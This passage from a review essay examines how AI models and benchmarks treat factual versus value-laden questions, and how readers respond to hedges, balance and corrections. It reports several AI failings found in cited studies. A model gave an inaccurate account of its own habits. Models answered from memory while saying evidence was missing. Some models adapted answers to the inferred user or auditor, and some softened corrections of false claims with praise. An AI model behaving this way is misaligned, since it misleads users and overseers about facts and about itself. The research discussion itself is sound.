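The correct answer to this question scores badly on even-handedness. Suppose instead that the question were whether a parent's freedom matters more than other children's safety, and the user wanted help with a debate. The best response would make each case equally well, and it would score 0 for consistency. Neither measure suits both kinds of question, so an average over a mixture of them is hard to interpret. VAL-Bench contains such a mixture. Its topics include who deserves credit for a scientific discovery, which is largely factual, and what legal rights fetuses should have, which is mainly about values.

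The scoring in *Polistemics* has a related problem. Suppose a party opposes a carbon tax on the grounds that people are not warming the planet. A good assistant would report this and add that the evidence shows otherwise. Under Peters and colleagues' rules, the assistant could lose marks for that addition because it distances the answer from the party's position and relies on outside knowledge. An assistant could also write "According to the party, people are warming the planet" without losing marks, even though this presents a settled fact as an opinion.

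OpenAI's scoring rules handle this better because they don't penalize factual disagreement as dismissing a user's viewpoint. But the grader still has to identify which disagreements are factual, so labeling questions by type would help here too.

### Missing hedges and needless ones

Another kind of audit looks for disputed claims that a model states too firmly. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to search for such claims in answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Gemini proposed topics on which GPT-4o-mini might answer without hedging, then wrote questions to test each idea. The researchers' examples included whether seed oils cause inflammation throughout the body and what mainly caused the collapse of Bronze Age civilisations. A program checked each answer for words on a list of hedges.

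A search like this will find patterns by luck if it tests enough of them. To limit these false alarms, the researchers asked how surprising each batch of 20 answers would be if the model left out hedges only a third of the time. They converted that probability, p, into an evidence score:

e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

Here κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the researchers choose in advance. If κ is 0.5 and p is 0.01, the score e is 5. Scores from separate batches are multiplied, so two such batches give 25. The score a pattern needs depends on how many patterns the search has tested and how many it reports. If it tests 20, reports 10 and allows a tenth of its reports to be false on average, each reported pattern needs a score of at least 20 / (10 × 0.1) = 20. The full method adjusts this threshold slightly.

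With 600 questions, each search produced about 12 patterns on average, and nearly all of them were confirmed when the researchers tested each with 100 new questions. When the researchers instead asked GPT-4o-mini to describe its own habits, it gave an average of 7.5 patterns per attempt, of which fewer than one was confirmed. A developer therefore can't rely on a model's description of itself to find where it is overconfident.

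The follow-up questions confirmed that the answers lacked hedging words, but they did not test Gemini's judgement that the claims were really in dispute. Counting hedging words is also a rough measure. "Nobody has found out yet" is a good answer to an open question, but it contains neither "may" nor "might". An answer could also include "may" in a passing remark and still state its main claim too firmly. GPT-4o-mini was an old model by the time of the study, so the results demonstrate the method better than they describe current assistants.

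Peters and colleagues tested newer models for overconfidence by tampering with the passages about party positions. Sometimes they removed the passage. Sometimes they rewrote it so that it no longer revealed the party's position, for example by calling peace in Europe a top priority without mentioning whether the party would send weapons. Sometimes they added a passage that gave the opposite position. They combined the scores for faithfulness, impartiality and calibration into an average for each condition in the German tests:

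| Passage given to the model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clear | 97% |
| Missing | 86% |
| Vague | 85% |
| Contradictory | 80% |

When the passage was vague, the models pointed this out only 61% of the time, and 24% of their answers included claims that weren't in the passage. When two passages conflicted, GPT-5.4 and Qwen often adopted the position in the first one, though this didn't happen in the Dutch tests. Claude mentioned both positions but didn't describe either fully.

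When there was no passage, GPT-5.4 always declined to answer. Claude and Qwen usually said that the evidence was missing, but often answered from memory anyway. These answers matched the party's real position 93% of the time for Claude and 79% for Qwen. The researchers counted all answers from memory as failures because they wanted models to stay within the evidence supplied. That rule is sensible for parties, which change their positions after a model's training ends, but it would be a poor one for questions about vaccines and autism, where an assistant that can't find a document should still give the answer it knows.

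There is less evidence about needless hedging. Peters and colleagues deducted marks when models expressed doubt about a clear passage, and the average score of 97% suggests that the models seldom did. But reporting a position stated in the first sentence of a passage takes little judgement. Madras and colleagues' search could provide a harder test if Gemini looked for topics on which a model hedges too often, with an answer key to establish that those topics are settled.

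### Whether the facts depend on who asks

An assistant might also give different facts to different people. *ConsistencyAI* (Banyas, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by asking 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics. It repeated each request 100 times, each time including a description of a different invented American, with details such as age, sex, education and occupation. A program then scored how similar the replies were in meaning, with a maximum of 1.

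The models' average similarity scores ranged from 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Grok 4. Replies about the US trade deficit were the most alike, at 0.92, and replies about housing costs the least, at 0.82. Replies on whether COVID-19 vaccines are safe and effective scored 0.86, about the same as replies on whether the US–Mexico border is secure. The vaccine question has much stronger evidence behind it, while the border question depends partly on how many illegal crossings a person would accept. Similarity scores are therefore of little use for telling whether a model treated a question as one of fact or of values.

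Replies also vary when the same person asks the same question twice. As a control, the researchers gave each model one description and one question, about the health effects of genetically modified food, 100 times. For 20 of the 25 models, replies to different people were less alike than repeated replies to the same person. If the description made no difference, 20 or more models would show this pattern only about once in 500 tries. But only 14 models varied more between people in the organisations and other names they mentioned, which is close to the half expected by chance. The descriptions seem to have changed the emphasis and explanation more than the sources. The control covered only one topic and one person, so it is hard to tell how much of the variation on other topics came from the descriptions.

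Some variation is helpful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave users under 21 simpler answers about the border, and compared showing documents there to showing a library card. This lowered its similarity score without necessarily changing any facts. Qwen3-Max's variation is harder to defend. It began some answers about the border with enforcement and others with geography. Users whose answers began with enforcement averaged 39 years old, compared with 21 for the others, and fewer of them were women. Banyas and colleagues infer that the model links age and sex to political views about the border, but it may simply have used a schoolbook opening for younger people.

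The measure also doesn't test whether answers are true. A model that told all 100 people that vaccines cause autism, in the same words, would get a perfect score. Banyas and colleagues say that they measure which facts a model selects, not whether those facts are true. To find out whether sceptical users get a weaker answer about vaccines, an auditor would also have to check each reply against the evidence.

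### Judges, changing services and inferred auditors

Most of these audits use models as judges, and the judges make mistakes. Peters and colleagues didn't check their judges' verdicts against people's. All three judges agreed only 76% of the time on whether a reply had softened a party's language. One of them, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, changed 9% of its impartiality verdicts when it judged the same replies again.

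Model judges can agree and still be wrong if they share a slant. When Anthropic checked the grades in its Paired Prompts test, GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of a sample and Claude Opus 4.1 agreed on 94%, but human raters agreed on only 85%. Some of the gap probably comes from careless or inconsistent human grading, but the models may also share ideas about fairness that many people don't.

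Auditors' questions can also differ from the ones people ask. Few users begin with a paragraph about their own age, education and occupation, or ask a chatbot why it believes in sweatshops. Many audits also reach the model through a programming interface, without the instructions, search tools and memory that companies add to their apps. Vasilyev avoided this by using the ordinary chat apps, but found that they could change without warning. On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January, and its scores shifted on exactly those days. Mistral's scores changed in the middle of the month along with its interface. On five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5, Claude Opus 5 gave noticeably more neutral scores. An auditor who tested on only one day could have reported any of these scores as the assistant's settled behaviour.

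A model may also adapt its political answers to who seems to be asking, as the earlier study of inferred auditors found. A political questionnaire may suggest a certain kind of person, such as an academic researcher, and answers adapted to that person will look like the model's own opinions. Vasilyev used temporary chats so that earlier conversations couldn't affect the scores. This makes the results easier to compare but leaves out the effect of what an assistant has learned about a regular user.

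Auditors could measure this effect by asking each question as several different people and several times as the same person. If the answer to a value question changed when only the user's age or sex did, the assistant would probably be guessing the user's priorities.

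## Studies of how readers take hedges, balance and labels

An assistant can label a question correctly and still mislead the user, because people understand labels such as "fact" and "opinion" in different ways. Many Americans have trouble telling the two apart, and some seem to call a claim an opinion when they mean they don't believe it.

### Sorting facts from opinions

In the Pew Research Center study *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News*, Mitchell, Gottfried and colleagues (2018) asked 5,035 American adults to sort statements into factual ones and opinions. A statement counted as factual if objective evidence could prove or disprove it, even if it was false, and as an opinion if it depended on the speaker's values and beliefs. The main test had five statements of each kind, and all five factual ones were true.

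Only 26% of people recognised all five factual statements, and 35% recognised all five opinions. Most people got at least three of the five right, 72% for the factual statements and 78% for the opinions, but someone guessing at random would do that half the time.

People were more likely to call a statement factual if it suited their party.

| Statement | Pew's label | Democrats who called it factual | Republicans who called it factual |
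|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama was born in the United States | Factual | 89% | 63% |
| Immigrants in the US illegally have some constitutional rights | Factual | 65% | 43% |
| A $15 minimum wage is essential for the US economy | Opinion | 37% | 17% |
| Immigrants in the US illegally are a very big problem | Opinion | 19% | 50% |

Some of these "errors" are debatable. Whether a $15 minimum wage is essential for the economy is a mixed question, because it depends on both what the wage would do and what counts as a healthy economy. But this ambiguity can't explain why a quarter of Americans failed to classify Obama's birthplace as a factual matter.

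The survey also asked people whether they agreed with the statements they had called opinions. When they had called a factual statement an opinion, they usually disagreed with it. So if an assistant calls a claim an opinion, some users may think it means the claim is wrong.

Mettler and Mondak (2024), in *Fact-opinion differentiation*, analysed a 2019 survey that repeated Pew's ten statements and added two more. Respondents sorted the ten correctly 64.6% of the time, compared with 69.3% in Pew's survey, and 45.7% did no better than chance on all twelve. One of the new statements was a false factual claim, that the Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old, and only 26% called it a statement of fact. Mettler and Mondak suspect many of the others thought that people who believe it are wrong but entitled to their opinion.

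Respondents with more education or political knowledge made fewer random mistakes than other respondents, but about as many partisan ones. People who felt much warmer towards one party's politicians than towards the other's made more partisan mistakes.

Some of the partisan gap comes from insincere answers. Graham and Yair (2025), in *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, ran four experiments with 10,614 people in the United States and Israel. They suspected that some respondents called a statement a fact or an opinion to show whether they agreed with it. So they asked one group whether each statement was accurate, or whether they agreed with it, before asking whether it was a fact or an opinion.

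This reduced the gap between political opponents in all four experiments, though one reduction could have been due to chance. Graham and Yair estimate that insincere answers inflate the gap by 50–60% in the United States and about 30% in Israel. If the sincere gap were 10 percentage points, an ordinary American survey would show 15 or 16. But people didn't sort the statements more accurately. Some had known the right answer and hidden it, while others had given the right answer only because it suited their side.

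An assistant could apply this by saying separately whether a claim is true and whether evidence could settle it. For the claim about the Earth's age, it could say, "That's false, and we know this from dating rocks."

### Moral claims that seem to have right answers

People also differ on whether a moral question can have a correct answer. In *The psychology of meta-ethics*, Goodwin and Darley (2008) gave 26 statements to 50 Princeton undergraduates, who marked each as true, false or an opinion. In a second experiment, 76 students said whether there could be a correct answer about each one.

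| Statement | Called it true | Said there could be a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Humans evolved from earlier primates | 68% | 83% |
| Robbing a bank to pay for a holiday is wrong | 61% | 83% |
| Conscious racial discrimination is wrong | 54% | 79% |
| Giving anonymously is good | 36% | 51% |
| Assisted death is permissible | 8% | 17% |
| Abortion is permissible | 2% | 22% |

On average, the students mildly agreed that abortion and assisted death were permissible, but nearly all of them called this an opinion. The low figures for these two issues therefore don't mean that the students opposed them. Only 13 of the 50 students classified all eight of their moral statements the same way, whether as truths or as opinions.

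Goodwin and Darley then told each student that somebody else had disagreed, and asked whether that person was surely mistaken or whether it was possible that neither of them was. This comes close to asking whether the disagreement was faultless in Kölbel's sense. In 70% of responses about moral statements in the second experiment, students treated the matter as having a correct answer and someone as mistaken. But the researchers had picked statements that each student felt strongly about, so the figure would probably be lower for moral questions in general. The students also all attended one elite university, so their responses are a poor guide to how assistant users in general would answer.

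If other users think like these students, "this depends on what you value" will sound natural in an answer about abortion and strange in one about robbing a bank. Beebe describes a follow-up in which Goodwin and Darley found that people saw a moral claim as more objective when they thought others agreed with it. A user who reads "people disagree about this" may therefore conclude that there is no right answer, even if the assistant meant to leave that open.

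### Balance and perceived agreement

Two opposing quotations can mislead readers about a settled question even when the correct figures are next to them. In Koehler's *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), participants saw how many critics had given each of ten films a positive, mixed or negative review, and estimated the film's overall score. Critics largely agreed that five of the films were good and were divided about the other five. Some participants also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative, and Koehler told them how he had chosen the excerpts.

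Those who read the excerpts distinguished less clearly between the two kinds of film. The effects were small to moderate, at 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations in three versions of the experiment. The largest came when participants had to rate each excerpt and so couldn't skip it. In that version, the average estimate for the acclaimed films was 84.0 out of 100 with the excerpts and 88.9 without them, while the estimates for the other films hardly differed.

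Koehler also tested a group who read two typical excerpts instead of two extreme ones. This group perceived more agreement among the critics than did people who saw only the counts. So the choice of quotations can raise or lower perceived agreement.

He then repeated the test with 402 people, using a panel of economists and real comments on subjects such as a carbon tax. Everyone saw what percentage of the panel agreed with a statement. People who also read a comment from each side perceived less agreement among the economists, and were less likely to think there was enough to guide government policy. According to Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance*, they were about a third less likely to believe there was a consensus.

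These experiments measured what participants thought experts believed, not what participants believed themselves. Koehler also describes earlier work by Dixon, Clarke and colleagues on vaccines and autism, in which readers of balanced articles thought experts were less certain and more divided. Other studies had mixed results. In one, conflicting articles increased perceived uncertainty about one issue and reduced it for another.

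Northwestern University's *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting* describes a study in which a clear statement of the consensus reduced the weight readers gave to climate change deniers. This is compatible with Koehler's results, because such a statement can weaken the effect of a dissenting quotation without removing it. If a user asks whether vaccines cause autism, the safest answer gives the finding and doesn't quote a dissenter. If the user asks about the dissenters, the assistant should say how the evidence stands before describing their views.

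Value questions usually have no expert consensus to distort, but telling people how others voted can still change their minds. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) showed 2,159 people two everyday disputes each from a Reddit forum. Participants decided whether the poster was at fault and said how confident they were. Some then saw what share of the forum's users agreed with them, while a control group did a task about the dispute's topic without seeing other people's verdicts. Everyone then judged the dispute again.

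People who had seen the split switched sides or became less confident in 15.9% of their judgements, compared with 5.3% in the control group. The split also made some people more confident. Among judgements where confidence could still rise, it rose in 25.9% of those made after seeing the split and 8.6% of those in the control group.

Participants saw only numbers, without arguments. An assistant that tells a user "60% of people put safety first" may therefore influence the user as well as inform them. The figure is enough for a user who wants to know what other people think, but reasons would be more useful to someone deciding what to think.

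### Words and numbers for uncertainty

Sources seem to lose little trust when they admit uncertainty. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as migration and global warming, presented as a single number, as a range, or with a warning in words that the number was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the warning was in words.

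One possible reason is that a range shows how large the uncertainty is, while "there is some uncertainty" leaves readers to guess. In the earlier wage rise example, "between 0 and 40 lost jobs" is more useful than "some jobs may be lost" because Ruth can see that her answer depends on the number and Omar can see that his doesn't.

Hedges can also stop people from relying on a chatbot's mistakes. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the system used first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and answered more accurately, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

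When an empirical question is open, impersonal wording such as "Nobody knows yet" is more accurate than "I'm not sure". If an assistant says "I'm not sure whether magnesium helps people sleep", a user may think that a better assistant would know. The experiment suggests that users may pay less attention to impersonal wording, but its questions had known answers, so it didn't test how users respond when an assistant honestly reports that the evidence is incomplete.

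In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that people overestimated how often a model's answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's own confidence, people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The questions had answer keys, so the results don't show how people would interpret a confident or hesitant answer to a question about values.

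### When a user has the facts wrong

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) studied how seven models respond when a user mentions something false while asking for something else. The researchers wrote false statements by completing exam questions with wrong answers. Simulated students and professors then mentioned these statements while asking the models for search terms, study resources or academic papers.

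The models pushed back in 65.3% of their replies, but often softly. For example, a model might indirectly call a statement "an oversimplification" rather than bluntly say it "is false". In 29.4% of all replies, a model pushed back but also praised or partly confirmed the statement, usually before pushing back.

The researchers then showed some of these replies to 300 people: 100 English speakers, 100 German speakers and 100 Chinese speakers. Each person read five replies of one type: an explicit correction, an indirect one, praise or confirmation followed by an indirect correction, or only praise or confirmation. To hide the purpose of the study, they asked participants to choose the best search terms from each reply. Participants also rated the statement's accuracy before and after reading.

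Among English and German speakers, only explicit corrections reliably changed ratings in the right direction. English speakers rated the false statements as inaccurate 46.7% of the time after explicit corrections and 28.7% of the time after indirect ones. For German speakers, the figures were 43.8% and 28.6%.

Even explicit corrections therefore failed more than half the time. Many participants may have missed the pushback because they were looking for search terms. Replies to requests like these averaged about 47 lines, and only two or three of those lines contained pushback. The test is fairly realistic in this respect, since a student who wants a reading list may also skim.

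Among Chinese speakers, the only type of reply that reliably helped began with praise or confirmation and then corrected the user indirectly. This could reflect a difference in how people read corrections, but it could also be a fluke. Each type of reply had only about 25 readers per language, and the three groups saw different sets of statements. The replies also came from the models' ordinary output, so they differed in more than how they phrased the correction.

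Earlier work counted a model as resisting pressure if it disagreed with the user anywhere in its reply. These results suggest that such scores overstate how many users learn that they were wrong.

### Answers that seem slanted

Readers' politics affect what they see as biased. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) cites a 2018 British survey in which 41% of left-wing respondents thought the BBC leaned right and 50% of right-wing respondents thought it leaned left. An assistant could draw similar complaints from both sides.

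In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall collected 180,126 judgements from 10,007 Americans about how 24 models answered 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all of the models' answers as leaning left. Republicans saw a stronger slant, but Democrats generally saw one too, which makes it harder to dismiss the result as readers objecting to views they don't share.

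When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, the answers were more ambivalent and people saw them as less slanted. Republicans also became slightly more interested in using the models.

More ambivalence often improves an answer to a question about values. But when a settled factual question divides the parties, an assistant could seem less slanted by expressing doubt that the evidence doesn't support.

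### Ways to signal the kind of question

An assistant could signal what kind of question it is answering by saying so plainly, by separating facts from values, or by giving numerical confidence. The examples below show how each might look in an answer to "Should schools turn away unvaccinated pupils?" The percentages in the last answer are invented.

| Form | Sample answer |
|---|---|
| Plain statement | "This depends partly on what you value. A strict rule would probably get more children vaccinated, but it would also keep some children out of school." |
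| Facts, then values | "The measles vaccine prevents most cases, and vaccination rates rose in California after it stopped accepting non-medical exemptions. It's harder to say how much they would rise where you live. The rest depends on your priorities. Preventing outbreaks is a reason to support the rule. If you think no child should miss school because of a parent's decision, that is a reason to oppose it." |
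| Numerical confidence | "I'm 99% sure that the measles vaccine prevents most cases, and 90% sure that a strict rule would raise vaccination rates in your area, probably by 1 to 5 percentage points. I can't give a probability that schools should adopt the rule, because that depends on how you weigh safety against access to school." |

The evidence is strongest for plain statements, but only on settled questions. Saying "this is false" in chatbot replies and stating the expert consensus in climate reporting both helped. Studies of balanced news give some idea of how people might react to "studies conflict", but those articles presented opposing claims or experts without a label. None of these experiments tested "this depends on what you value". Pew's results suggest that some users would take that phrase to mean the whole question is a matter of opinion, including whether the rule would work.

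Separating facts from values should reduce that risk, but none of these studies tested an answer that does this. The nearest evidence comes from Graham and Yair, who found that asking people about a statement's accuracy first made their classifications less partisan but no more accurate. However, they changed the order of survey questions, not the order of an answer. A split answer is also longer, so a user who skims may miss where it moves from facts to values.

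Numerical confidence has been useful mainly for quantities.

Van der Bles and colleagues tested ranges around published figures, similar to "1 to 5 percentage points". They did not test a chatbot's claim to be 90% sure, and a user might read "90%" as the share of experts who agree. Both kinds of number also cover only the factual part of the answer, so they may draw attention away from the part the user has to decide.

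An assistant can combine these forms. For the question about schools, it could open with "this depends partly on what you value", then give the facts, with a range where one exists, and then the considerations on each side. The opening makes clear that the question is partly about values, and the rest shows which parts evidence can answer. This seems the most sensible choice for now, although the support for it comes from studies of each form separately, not from a test of the whole answer.
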